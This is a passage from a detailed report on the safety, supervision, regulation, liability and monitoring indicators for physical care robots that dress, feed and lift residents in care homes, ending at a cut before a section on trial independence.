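Many residents with dementia can still decide if they get the right support. Staff can show the cardigan, let the resident touch the gripper, explain one step at a time and choose a time of day when the resident is most alert. A relative may know which gesture means "no". In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires practicable help of this kind before anyone treats a person as unable to decide. If the resident still cannot decide, others may decide in the resident's best interests, but that does not make every method of care acceptable.

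The same Act defines restraint as using or threatening force to do something that the person resists, or restricting their freedom of movement, whether or not they resist. A robot that keeps pulling a sleeve while a resident pulls away can meet the first part, even at 5 newtons. A robot arm that blocks someone from leaving a chair can meet the second. The Act allows carers to restrain a person who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to that person and the restraint is proportionate. Finishing the morning dressing on time would not justify restraint. Changing soaked clothes that are damaging the skin might, but care workers should do this themselves, because they can judge from moment to moment whether to continue.

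Engineers can easily mistake refusal for a technical fault. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), able-bodied participants refused to open their mouths so that the team could test its anomaly detector. Detecting refusal is useful, but the robot should not then try again as if it had missed the mouth, because the resident may have had enough.

### Can a care worker watch the robot?

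The dance workshop shows how much attention is needed when a person is responsible for stopping a robot. One person watched the robot with her hand over the stop button while another controlled the software. She pressed the button about two seconds after the arm changed direction towards the dancer. The second robot in the room had its own button operator. A care worker steadying a resident with both hands could not press a button like this.

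Laboratory studies have also long found that people check an automated system less closely when it is reliable, especially if they have other work to do. If a dangerous snag occurs once in 500 dressings and a care worker supervises five dressings a shift, they would see one about every 100 shifts. Short trials with researchers in the room cannot show how closely the worker would be watching after that many shifts.

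Too many alarms have a similar effect. In hospitals, staff who hear frequent false alarms may respond late or not at all, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If care robots raise 40 alarms in a shift and only two need action, staff will usually feel justified in ignoring the next one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable systems whose alerts add to their mental load. A request to move a plate should therefore sound different from an alarm about a trapped arm.

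Training can help if it is hands-on. Care workers should practise freeing a sleeve with the power off, lowering a weighted sling by hand and removing a utensil from a frozen robot arm. Agency staff should do this before their first shift with the robot. The University of York describes a team that prepared a survey of health and social care professionals on what training they would need for physically assistive robots.

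Even staff trained to intervene may be elsewhere. *Supporting "Stop and Watch" in elderly care with socially assistive robots* (Tuyen, Georgara and colleagues) reports that staff shortages and frequent rotation make it easier to miss changes in residents' health. The same conditions would make it easier to miss a robot's mistake. Intervening is even harder at night. If two care workers are on duty and a hoist transfer needs both, nobody is free to help a resident who is with a robot in another room. The robot should not begin a task until a named person has accepted responsibility for it.

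#### How many robots can one person supervise?

If six robots each need three minutes of help every 20 minutes, they will take up 90% of one care worker's time (18 minutes in every 20). This doesn't include the time robots spend waiting when several need help at once.

Queues form because two robots can need help at once. In a simple model with random requests and varying help times, each robot works for an average of 17 minutes and then needs an average of three minutes of help. With six robots, the care worker is already busy when about two in three requests arrive, and the average wait is nearly four minutes. With three robots, the care worker is busy when about three in ten requests arrive, and the average wait is one minute. A four-minute wait is tolerable when a robot has dropped food, but not when a resident is dizzy or choking.

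These numbers are illustrative, but researchers in Nanavati and colleagues' six campus meals stepped in even more often, about once every 12 minutes.

### Does a care worker always have to be present?

The case for having someone always present is strongest when the resident cannot wait for help. *Physical AI* argues that, in general, a robot needs a safe way to wait if human help may arrive too late. A seated resident whose sleeve is slack can wait for a while, but a resident who is falling cannot. Remote supervisors also cannot do the most important physical tasks. Of the 24 interventions during the campus meals, 15 were physical, so a remote supervisor could have handled at most nine.

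The argument for shared supervision is that keeping a staff member in the room throughout takes up staff time and can reduce the benefit to the resident. Nanavati and colleagues note that people can feel self-conscious or pressured when a caregiver feeds them. Having someone stand over the robot for the whole meal could bring back some of that feeling. A staff member in the room also offers less protection if they have stopped paying attention.

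Different tasks need different arrangements:

- **Lifting and transfer:** A care worker should stay beside the resident throughout, with a second within call. Remote supervision is unsuitable.
- **Dressing:** A care worker should stay within arm's reach. Shared supervision might become reasonable for seated residents who can reliably slip an arm out of a loose sleeve, but only after supervised use has shown this.
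- **Feeding:** One care worker could supervise a few residents in the same dining room if each can swallow safely, turn away and call for help. Residents at risk of choking need someone next to them.
- **Walking:** Shared supervision fits residents who already walk alone with an ordinary frame. Anyone who needs steadying should have a care worker at their side.

Remote staff can restart software or help a resident choose food while the robot is away from the resident's body. They should not be able to restart a movement that touches the resident, because a camera may not show a hand caught under a cloth.

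## What do standards and laws require?

Some of these staffing arrangements are legal duties, while others are only good practice. The laws that apply depend mainly on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the robot. A mobile robot arm can count as an ordinary machine if it is intended to fetch a cup and as a medical device if it is intended to exercise a stiff shoulder, and one intended to dress residents falls somewhere between the two.

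### One robot, three purposes

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include treating a disease and compensating for an injury or disability. The label, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of this intention.

| Purpose | Probable status in the EU | Main safety standards | Who checks it before sale |
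|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a cup | Machine | ISO 13482, for service robots | Usually the manufacturer alone |
| Dressing a resident | Machine, or medical device if the manufacturer says it compensates for a disability | ISO 13482, or the IEC 60601 series for medical electrical equipment | Often the manufacturer alone, on either route |
| Exercising a shoulder to treat stiffness after a stroke | Medical device | IEC 60601 series, with a part on rehabilitation robots | An independent body as well |

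A manufacturer is probably selling a medical device if it advertises that its robot "helps people dress after a stroke", but probably not if it advertises that the same robot "saves staff time in the morning". The risk of a snagged sleeve is the same in both cases. Classification as a medical device adds a clinical evaluation and stricter follow-up after sale, but not necessarily an outside check, because a powered device that neither treats nor diagnoses usually falls into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

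Some companies already sell both medical and non-medical versions of a product. The Japanese company Cyberdyne, for example, offers its powered suit HAL in a medical version, which Japan approved in 2015 for certain nerve and muscle diseases, and in a version that supports care workers' backs when they lift.

A robot that does all three tasks has to meet the rules for each. If a care home starts using a cup-fetching robot to exercise residents' shoulders, the robot's existing certification does not cover the new use.

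### What the robot standards leave out

Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers in the EU have a strong reason to follow them. If a product follows a standard that the EU has formally listed as "harmonised", authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO's standard for industrial robot arms, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1, 2025), excludes healthcare robots, medical robots, aids for physically impaired people, and any lifting or transporting of people. It also treats the arm as an incomplete machine. A cobot's certificate under this standard therefore does not cover its use in a care home, even if the arm is identical. The test results behind the certificate, such as those on how reliably the brakes hold, can still be useful evidence.

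ISO 13482 is the closest standard for a dressing robot. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is due to replace it. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. There has been no sign of publication since, so the 2014 edition remains current.

ISO's 2024 draft shows the direction of the revision, though details may have changed since:

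- **Contact:** The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, and it handles contact during interaction separately from collisions. This suits dressing much better than the industrial approach. But a manufacturer still has to set the force limit without good data on frail people.
- **Control reliability:** A binding annex sets how reliable each safety function must be. Designers rate how severe an injury could be, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether the person could avoid harm.
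- **Joints:** A clause deals with assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range. It is in the chapter on wearable robots, although a robot that pulls on a sleeve can also twist a shoulder.
- **Older people:** Some of the standards that the draft relies on contain figures for body size and walking speed. A footnote requires designers to consider whether such figures suit elderly users.

The draft also drops the clauses on robots that carry people and contains no requirements for transporting people. ISO is also developing ISO 25874, a standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which also excludes lifting people. The South Korean care workers most wanted robots for transfer, but none of these three standards covers it. Designers can turn to ISO 10535, the standard for patient hoists, but it was written for conventional hoists rather than machines that choose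 their own movements.

IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), sets performance criteria for robots that support daily activities and mobility ("AAL" stands for active assisted living). It explicitly excludes safety, so a robot could meet the standard without anyone having checked how hard it pulls.

### How reliable does a safety function have to be?

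A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is a dressing robot's monitor, which slackens the sleeve when the robot pulls too hard. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades such functions by performance level, from a to e, while IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Both express reliability as the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

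| Performance level | Average operating time per dangerous failure | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 333,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours | 3 |

A million hours is about 114 years of non-stop operation, but 1,000 robots that each work four hours a day run for a total of 1.46 million hours a year. If their force monitors only just met level d, one or two would fail dangerously every year. At level e, there would be at most about one such failure every seven years. The failure hurts a resident only if a sleeve snags before someone notices that the monitor has failed, so the robot should test the monitor before each dressing.

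ISO 13849-1 bases the level on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A padded cobot that often works next to a factory worker could bruise the worker, who can usually step aside, so the standard's decision chart gives level b. A resident with one arm in a sleeve could suffer a fracture with lasting effects, is exposed throughout the task and cannot step aside, so the chart gives level e.

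(This is a simplified use of the chart, and a standard for a particular type of robot can set its own levels.)

So frailty affects how reliable the force monitor has to be, as well as the force at which it reacts. Cobot makers commonly rate their built-in safety functions at level d, which might not be enough for dressing. A gripper that slips mechanically at a low force would help, because the designer can count that protection first, and the electronics then don't have to be as reliable.

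#### Why a neural network is hard to rate

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a conventional safety function from data on its parts, such as how long a relay lasts. They lower the estimate if the function has duplicate channels or self-tests that detect faults. Software design errors are not caused by wear and do not occur at random, so for these the standards rely on a disciplined process in which developers specify what the software must do, review the code and test it against the specification.

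Neither method suits a neural network. When a learned controller misjudges the position of a hidden elbow, no part has broken, so a duplicate channel would not help. The error rate also varies between care homes, depending on how residents hold their arms. Nobody can completely specify how an arm looks under a cardigan, and reviewing millions of weights line by line would reveal very little.

Testing alone is a slow way to show that a network is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. One robot working four hours a day would take about 2,050 years. A thousand robots would take about two years, and any update to the network during that time would mean starting again.

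ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which nobody yet knows suitable measures. One measure it discusses is a conventional checker that supervises the learned part. If a force monitor supervises a neural network in this way, engineers can assign a performance level to the monitor without having to assign one to the network.

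### EU law in December 2026

The Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new machines in the EU, but only for a few more weeks.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Since 26 May 2021 | The Medical Devices Regulation applies. |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules start to apply to products sold from then on. |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Directive. |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties start for a list of sensitive uses. |
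| 2 August 2028 | These duties start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Equivalent rules for machines are due by the same date. |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets duties for high-risk systems that include risk management, good training data, logging and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

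The same amendment exempted machines from these direct duties. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should not have to have one machine assessed twice, but that the effect in practice will depend on what the Commission writes.

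In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards made for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, and it concerns quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The AI Act still applies directly to medical robots, but a manufacturer that sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives the manufacturer a reason to delay a major retraining of the controller, even one that would make the robot safer.

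#### Does a learned controller need an outside assessment?

From January 2027, six categories of machinery need an assessment by an independent body. Two of them concern machine learning, according to the European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation. They cover safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions.

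The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that learned during training and then stay fixed. Most commercial systems are of the second kind. If a fixed network detects the resident's arm and triggers the protective stop, the broader reading requires an independent assessment, while the narrower one may let the manufacturer certify the robot itself.

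A manufacturer can avoid the question by giving every safety function to conventional software and leaving the learned controller to choose the movements. This is good engineering, but it means no outside body has to examine the learned controller, so nobody independent would check whether it treats a resident's refusal as a disturbance to overcome.

Whether a learned dressing controller is high-risk under the amended AI Act still depends on the Machinery Regulation, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law also requires an independent assessment. The amended Act also counts AI as a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health and safety. The controller could easily meet that test, but that alone would not make it high-risk.

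A robot that watches residents' faces could also come under the AI Act if it recognises emotions, which is on the list of sensitive uses with duties from December 2027. The Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain, so a camera that detects fear would fall in this category but one that detects pain would not, even though fear and pain may look the same on the face of a resident with a snagged sleeve.

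### Four regulators in the United Kingdom

In England, one dressing robot can concern several authorities:

- The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the rules on machinery supplied for workplaces. It also protects staff who use the robot, although local councils do this in many homes without nursing care.
- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible if the robot is a medical device.
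- The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects the care home, which has to provide safe care and use its equipment safely.

Since 2015 the CQC, rather than HSE, has usually taken the lead in England when poor care by a registered provider harms a resident. HSE or the council leads when a robot injures a care worker. If a robot's arm hits both a resident and a worker, two authorities may investigate the same incident. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own care inspectorates.

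UK rules on lifting equipment also require a robot that lifts people to have a thorough examination by a competent person at least every six months. The examiner looks for faults such as worn straps and weak brakes. This examination may not reveal that a software update has changed the robot's behaviour.

Great Britain's machinery rules date from 2008 and implement the old EU Directive. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law, and its Department for the Economy (2026) has assessed the latest amendment. From January 2027, manufacturers may therefore face newer requirements in Northern Ireland than in Great Britain. Many will presumably build one version of a robot to the EU rules, since Great Britain also accepts the EU's CE mark on machinery.

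### The United States, Japan and China

The US Food and Drug Administration has a category for "daily activity assist devices", which includes dressing, eating and transfer aids with a medical purpose. These are in the lowest risk class and normally need no review before sale. A device loses this exemption if it uses fundamentally different technology from existing ones, as a robot arm with a learned controller could well do. For AI devices that do need review, the agency can approve a plan for future software updates in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. Federal rules also require nursing homes to provide enough supervision and suitable assistive devices to prevent accidents.

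Japan adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard and has the longest experience with it. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed part of which detaches to form a wheelchair, was certified to the standard in 2014. China also has a voluntary national standard modelled on ISO 13482. In 2025, two Chinese ministries started a pilot programme for care robots in private homes and care institutions. In both countries, a robot with a medical purpose must meet medical-device law instead.

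### Is a dedicated regulator needed?

In July 2025 the UK's Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report co-led by Massimiliano Zecca of Loughborough University. Its nine recommendations include safety standards backed by law, regular testing and certification in varied homes, and a dedicated UK regulator for service and assistive robots. According to Flaig's *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care*, the report's author, Helen Meese, argues that existing rules were designed mainly for industrial and medical settings and need adapting to the home.

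The report concerns socially assistive robots in private homes, where there may be no employer, inspector or trained staff. Care homes have all three, so the case for a new regulator is weaker there, even though the collaborative robots they use do more dangerous things.

ROSTER is a project by researchers in Bristol, Hertfordshire and Nottingham. Its summary, *Scoping an industry safety standard for robots in health and social care*, points out that standards define how a robot should be built and operate but not the quality of the care it helps to provide. In a care home, for example, a dressing robot could stay within every force limit and still leave a resident half-dressed in a cold room. The team wants care with robots to meet the same standards as care by people alone, and has worked with regulators, manufacturers and users towards a draft standard.

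The opposing view is that existing rules are sufficient if authorities apply them well, and that more rules mainly add cost. The EU moved in this direction when it removed machines from the AI Act's direct duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release (2026) lists "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the benefits, and the amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. (The vote covered many other changes, so it is only a rough sign of support for this one.)

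English regulators already have most of the legal powers they need to oversee robots in care homes. They can act against an unsafe machine, an unsafe workplace or unsafe care. However, they lack agreed tests for a robot that handles frail people, and a Care Quality Commission inspector has little basis for judging a controller trained by machine learning. A new regulator would start with the same problem. A standard for robots that give physical care, along with an agreement on which existing regulator leads, would probably help sooner than a new regulator would.

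### Who answers for a failure?

If a sleeve snags and a dressing robot breaks a resident's arm, several organisations may have contributed: the maker of the robot arm, the integrator that adapted it for dressing, the supplier of the AI model and the care home.

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| A joint sensor in the arm failed. | The arm's maker, and the integrator that sold the finished robot |
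| The force limit was far too high for frail residents. | The integrator |
| A hosted AI model changed overnight and pulled differently. | The integrator, which may then claim against the model's supplier |
| Staff used the robot on a resident outside its operating conditions, or left the room. | The care provider |
| A care home installed dressing software that the manufacturer had not planned for. | The care provider, possibly as the robot's new manufacturer |

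The integrator appears most often because an industrial arm is an incomplete machine, and the firm that completes it takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under the new Machinery Regulation, so does anyone who substantially modifies a machine. A software change alone counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard that requires extra protection, so care homes should be wary of cheap add-ons.

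New EU liability rules will soon make it easier for an injured resident to claim compensation. The rules treat software as a product and do not require proof that anybody was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that it exists. The supplier of a faulty software component can be liable alongside the robot's manufacturer.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its AI supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The European Union's amendment does not include this duty among those the Commission has to carry over to machines. It also leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

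If a dressing robot counts as a machine, its integrator needs a contract that guarantees advance notice of model changes. The care home should ask for the same notice, and for the right to refuse an update until the manufacturer has repeated its tests. After any injury, it should also keep the robot's logs, including the software version and force readings. Without those logs, the companies can blame each other, and the care worker who was in the room may be the easiest person to blame.

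## Which indicators show whether the robot is safe in use?

A care home can build its safety indicators from the robot's logs and from staff records such as incident forms and skin checks. The logs can help before an injury as well as after one. For example, if the pull on residents' sleeves has gradually increased over a month, staff can see this in the force log while there is still time to act.

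### Outcome indicators and early indicators

Outcome indicators count harm that has already happened, such as falls, skin tears, fractures and, with a feeding robot, choking. Early indicators count events that may come before harm. For a dressing robot, they include:

- force exceedances, when the pull on the sleeve passes a set level
- safety-filter interventions, when the filter changes or blocks a movement
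- carer takeovers, when a care worker has to finish the dressing by hand
- near misses, such as an oxygen tube that almost came loose

Safety engineers call outcome indicators, such as fractures, "lagging" and early indicators, such as force exceedances, "leading". Fractures obviously matter, but they are so rare that a home could wait years for a clear pattern. Force exceedances are common enough to show a change within days, but they are useful only if they are related to injuries.

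*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) separates evidence about how a robot copes with failures from evidence about physical contact, such as force and pressure. A robot that helps residents dress needs indicators for both, because it could recover from every snag but still press too hard while doing so.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists frequent safety-filter activation, longer task times and more human interventions as signs that safety margins are gradually shrinking, even when no single event counts as a failure.

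### Every indicator should test a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products best known for its use with self-driving cars, requires each indicator to be linked to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. An indicator combines a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to respond.

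This forces the manufacturer to make numerical claims that a test could disprove, such as "The pull never passes 35 newtons" rather than "Snags are rare."

A measurement that crosses its threshold shows that the safety claim is false, but a measurement within the threshold does not show that the claim is true. For example, a force sensor in the robot's wrist may read within its threshold while a seam presses too hard on a person's elbow, because the sensor cannot measure force there.

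UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on outcome indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing what the early indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and adjusting the indicators if the predictions were wrong. Early and outcome indicators need different review schedules. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) recalculates confidence in a safety argument from early indicators over a moving window of time, and notes that outcome indicators change less often, when new data arrive. A care home might review forces every week and fractures every quarter.

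The response can range from a small restriction to a complete stop. For self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering the speed, reducing the operating area and, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. The equivalents for a dressing robot would be pulling clothes more slowly, not handling thick cardigans, and switching off every robot of that model in all homes.

### Twelve indicators for the dressing task

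The table is for a robot that dresses seated residents while a care worker stays within arm's reach. Three trigger levels come from published studies named in the table. The others are illustrative, so a manufacturer would have to set them from supervised trials.

| Indicator | Claim | Definition and unit | Data source | Trigger level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tears | The robot causes no more tears than dressing by hand. | New tears on the dressed arm per 1,000 dressings | Skin checks before and after dressing | Rate above that for dressing by hand (illustrative) | Stop using the robot. After any single tear, stop for that resident and review the log. |
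| Falls and fractures | Dressing causes neither. | Falls during dressing, and fractures of the dressed arm found within two days, per 1,000 dressings | Incident forms and hospital letters | One (illustrative) | Stop using the robot in this home until the investigation ends. |
| Force exceedances | The pull never passes 35 N. | Dressings with a pull above 35 N, per 1,000 | Force log | One (35 N is from Rafiq and colleagues) | Take the robot out of use and send the log to the manufacturer. |
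| High force readings | Forces match those in the trials. | Share of readings above 8 N, in % | Force log | 5% (from Hao and colleagues) | Look for new garments or stiffer joints. |
| Safety-filter interventions | They are at most twice as frequent as in the trials. | Dressings with an intervention, per 100 | Filter log | Twice the trial rate (illustrative) | The manufacturer examines the blocked commands. |
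| Carer takeovers | The robot completes more than 90% of dressings. | Dressings finished by hand, per 100 | Robot log and staff reports | 10 (from Rafiq and colleagues) | Narrow the operating conditions. |
| Near misses | The hazard list covers what happens in use. | Events that could have hurt someone, per 1,000 dressings | Staff reports | One event that is not on the list (illustrative) | Stop using the robot in that situation and analyse the new hazard. |
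| False alarms | Staff get at most two a day. | Alarms that needed no action, per day | Alarm log and staff replies | Three a day among 20 residents (illustrative) | Fix the cause without muting real alarms. |
| Recovery time | Nobody stays half-dressed for more than two minutes after a fault. | Minutes from the fault until the resident is free and covered | Robot log and a tap by the care worker | 2 minutes (illustrative) | Change the staffing or repeat the release training. |
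| Refusals and distress | No resident refuses or shows distress twice in a week. | Refusals, cries, grimaces or pulling away, per resident per week | Care worker's notes | Two (illustrative) | Offer dressing by hand and review consent. |
| Missed refusals | The robot slackens the sleeve at every refusal. | Refusals after which it kept pulling, per 100 refusals | Care worker's notes, matched to the force log | One (illustrative) | Stop for that resident and repeat the refusal tests. |
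| Gap between groups | No group does more than twice as badly as the average. | A group's rate of takeovers, refusals or high forces, divided by the home's average | All of the records above | 2 (illustrative) | Exclude the group until the cause is clear. |

The 8-newton level is the 95th percentile of the forces in Hao and colleagues' data, so about 5% of those readings were higher. If 12% of readings in a care home are higher, the robot is probably encountering garments or bodies that were rare in that data. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) used a lower threshold of 5.4 newtons, based on the forces in successful and safe dressing trials. Both numbers come from research volunteers, so neither is a safe limit for residents.

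The takeover level comes from a design target for aborted dressings. If takeovers reach that level, the robot should be reviewed, and staff should never be pressured to wait longer before taking over.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would add to each row a deadline for the response and the name of the person responsible. After a skin tear, for example, the nurse in charge could have to respond before the robot dresses anyone else. The paper also warns that monitors can fail. A force sensor stuck at zero would never record excessive force, so staff could hang a one-kilogram weight from the gripper every week and check that the reading rises by about 10 newtons.

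#### Results by resident group

An average can hide poor outcomes in one group of residents. El Genedy-Kalyoncu and colleagues followed 101 nursing-home residents in Berlin, and 19 of them had a new skin tear after 12 weeks. Three of the five underweight residents had one, compared with 16 of the other 96. The share was 33% among residents with more severe cognitive impairment and 14% among the rest. These groups are small, but both differences are large enough to justify counting the groups separately.

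For a dressing robot, useful groups would be residents with previous skin tears, low weight, contractures, tremor or advanced dementia. The home should also record who never uses the robot. If frail residents gradually stop using it, the injury rate will fall even though the robot is no safer.

### How often are residents hurt already?

To tell whether the robot has made residents less safe, a home needs to know how often they were hurt before it was introduced. Published rates give a rough idea of this. The largest English data set on falls is in *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026), which used app records from more than 1,700 care homes. The UK trial *Multifactorial falls prevention programme compared with usual care in UK care homes* counted falls in homes with and without a prevention programme. The US trial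 plan *CONNECT for quality* based its assumed fall rate on an earlier study and national data.

Carville, Leslie and colleagues (2014) compared skin-tear rates under usual skin care and with moisturiser in 14 Australian facilities (*The effectiveness of a twice-daily skin-moisturising regimen*). The last column of the table converts each rate to a figure for a full home of 80 residents.

| Harm | Setting | Published rate | In a home with 80 residents |
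|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | England, routine records | 1,249 per 1,000 residents a year | 100 a year |
| Falls | UK trial, usual care | 10.4 per 1,000 resident days | 304 a year |
| Falls | UK trial, prevention programme | 6.0 per 1,000 resident days | 175 a year |
| Falls | US, planning assumption | 1.5 per bed a year | 120 a year |
| Skin tears | Australia, usual care | 10.57 per 1,000 occupied bed days | 309 a year |
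| Skin tears | Australia, moisturiser twice a day | 5.76 per 1,000 occupied bed days | 168 a year |

The two British figures for usual care differ by a factor of three. The residents were different, and researchers who are looking for falls in a trial will probably find more of them. The English rate is also approximate. Gertner and colleagues report 23,621 falls among 12,012 residents, half of them selected because they had fallen, and it is not obvious how these counts lead to 1,249 per 1,000.

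Skin-tear rates vary even more. *Pilot randomised controlled trial of protective socks against usual care* cites a review in which the incidence in US care homes ranged from 2.23% to 41.5%. Some of this range must come from differences in how people checked for tears. In the Berlin study, dermatologists examined residents from head to toe, but only at the start and after 12 weeks, so they could have missed a tear that appeared in week 2 and had healed by week 8.

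A home should therefore start measuring its own baseline well before the robot arrives. In the English study, care homes' recording took about three months to settle after they adopted the app. If a home introduces a new incident form and a new robot in the same week, the extra incidents captured by the form will look like an increase in harm.

#### Harm that the robot did not cause

In the English records, falls were most frequent between 5 and 11 a.m., and just over half of those with a recorded location happened in bedrooms. A dressing robot would work in bedrooms during those hours, so some residents would fall near it by coincidence. The fair comparison is with falls in the same rooms and hours before the robot was introduced, or with falls among similar residents whom staff still dress.

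Other changes in care can hide harm from a robot. In the Australian trial, moisturiser nearly halved the rate of skin tears, from 10.57 per 1,000 bed days under usual care to 5.76. If a home introduced moisturiser and a dressing robot together, and the robot added 4 tears per 1,000 bed days, the total would be 9.76. This is still below the rate under usual care, so the robot would seem to have done no harm.

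The home should still count all falls and skin tears, including those far from the robot. A data snapshot by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found more serious falls in nursing homes with lower nurse staffing. If a home cuts staff because it has bought a robot, residents may fall in the corridor without those falls appearing in the robot's own record.

### How long does it take to notice a change?

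Suppose a home normally has nine events in a certain period and decides to investigate if it has 15 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce 15 or more about 4% of the time. If the true rate has doubled to 18, the count will reach 15 about 79% of the time. So to detect a doubling, a home has to monitor events for roughly as long as it normally takes nine to occur.

The next table uses the English rate for falls and the Australian rate for skin tears. It assumes that 2.5% of falls cause major injury, the share among the English falls whose severity was recorded. The last row uses the American rate given earlier for fractures without a fall or a blow.

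| Event | Normal number in one home | Time to detect a doubling in one home | Across 100 such homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tears | 309 a year | 11 days | Less than a day |
| Falls | 100 a year | 5 weeks | Less than a day |
| Falls with major injury | 2.5 a year | 3.6 years | 2 weeks |
| Fractures without a fall or blow | 0.67 a year | 13 years | 7 weeks |

A single home can quickly spot a large rise in common injuries but has almost no chance of spotting a rise in serious ones. If a hundred homes pool their data, they collect as much in two weeks as one home does in almost four years. The manufacturer could then find a dangerous flaw in a controller after a handful of fractures across the country instead of a handful in every home.

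These times are optimistic, for several reasons:

- A doubling is a very large change. To detect a 10% rise in skin tears, about 31 extra a year, the home would need roughly two years.
- A home that repeats the skin-tear test every 11 days will have one or two false alarms a year.
- Injuries happen repeatedly to the same people. In the trial *Pilot parallel randomised controlled trial of protective socks against usual care*, 18 of 90 people had 31 skin tears between them, and some had several. One resident's bad fortnight could set off the alarm.

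Residents of the same home also resemble each other, because they share staff, routines and perhaps a laundry that shrinks cardigans. Statisticians measure this with a correlation between 0 (no resemblance) and 1 (everyone in the home has the same result), and use it to calculate how many independent people a sample is worth:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (number per home − 1) × correlation)

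If the correlation between residents of the same home is 0.034, as Carville and colleagues report for skin tears, 5,000 residents spread evenly across 100 homes provide about as much information as 1,900 independent residents. With the Berlin study's figure of 0.172, that number falls to about 530. Comparing each home with its own past removes part of this problem, and even 530 is far more than the 50 residents in one home.

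Care homes can pool their counts only if they use the same definition of a skin tear, check skin on the same schedule and record which software each robot was running.

### What does a record without injuries prove?

A manufacturer may say that its robot has never hurt anyone. How much this proves depends on how often the robot has been used. If each dressing has a probability p of causing an injury, the probability of n dressings without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is approximately:

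upper bound = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than the bound.

The main dressing study by Hao and colleagues included 168 trials with the final controller. It does not report a count of injuries, but if there were none and the trials were independent, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 3 ÷ 168, or about 1.8% per dressing. A home with 80 dressings a day could then still have about 1.4 injuries a day from dressing. At the Australian rate, the same home has 0.85 skin tears a day from all causes, so a robot that caused no injuries in 168 trials could still more than double the number of injuries in the home.

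To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the robot needs about 300,000 dressings without an injury:

| Where the dressings take place | Dressings a day | Time to reach 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One home | 80 | About 10 years |
| 10 homes | 800 | About 1 year |
| 100 homes | 8,000 | 5 to 6 weeks |

If one injury occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the robot must complete about 474,000 dressings to support the same claim.

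"Without an injury" also needs a definition. Over ten years, the residents of an 80-person home would have about 3,000 skin tears from other causes, and staff would find some of them shortly after the robot had dressed someone, so the indicator table requires a skin check before dressing as well as after. For minor injuries, comparing the robot with dressing by hand makes more sense than aiming for zero. The 1 in 100,000 claim suits serious injuries such as fractures.

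#### Why 168 trials are not 168 independent tests

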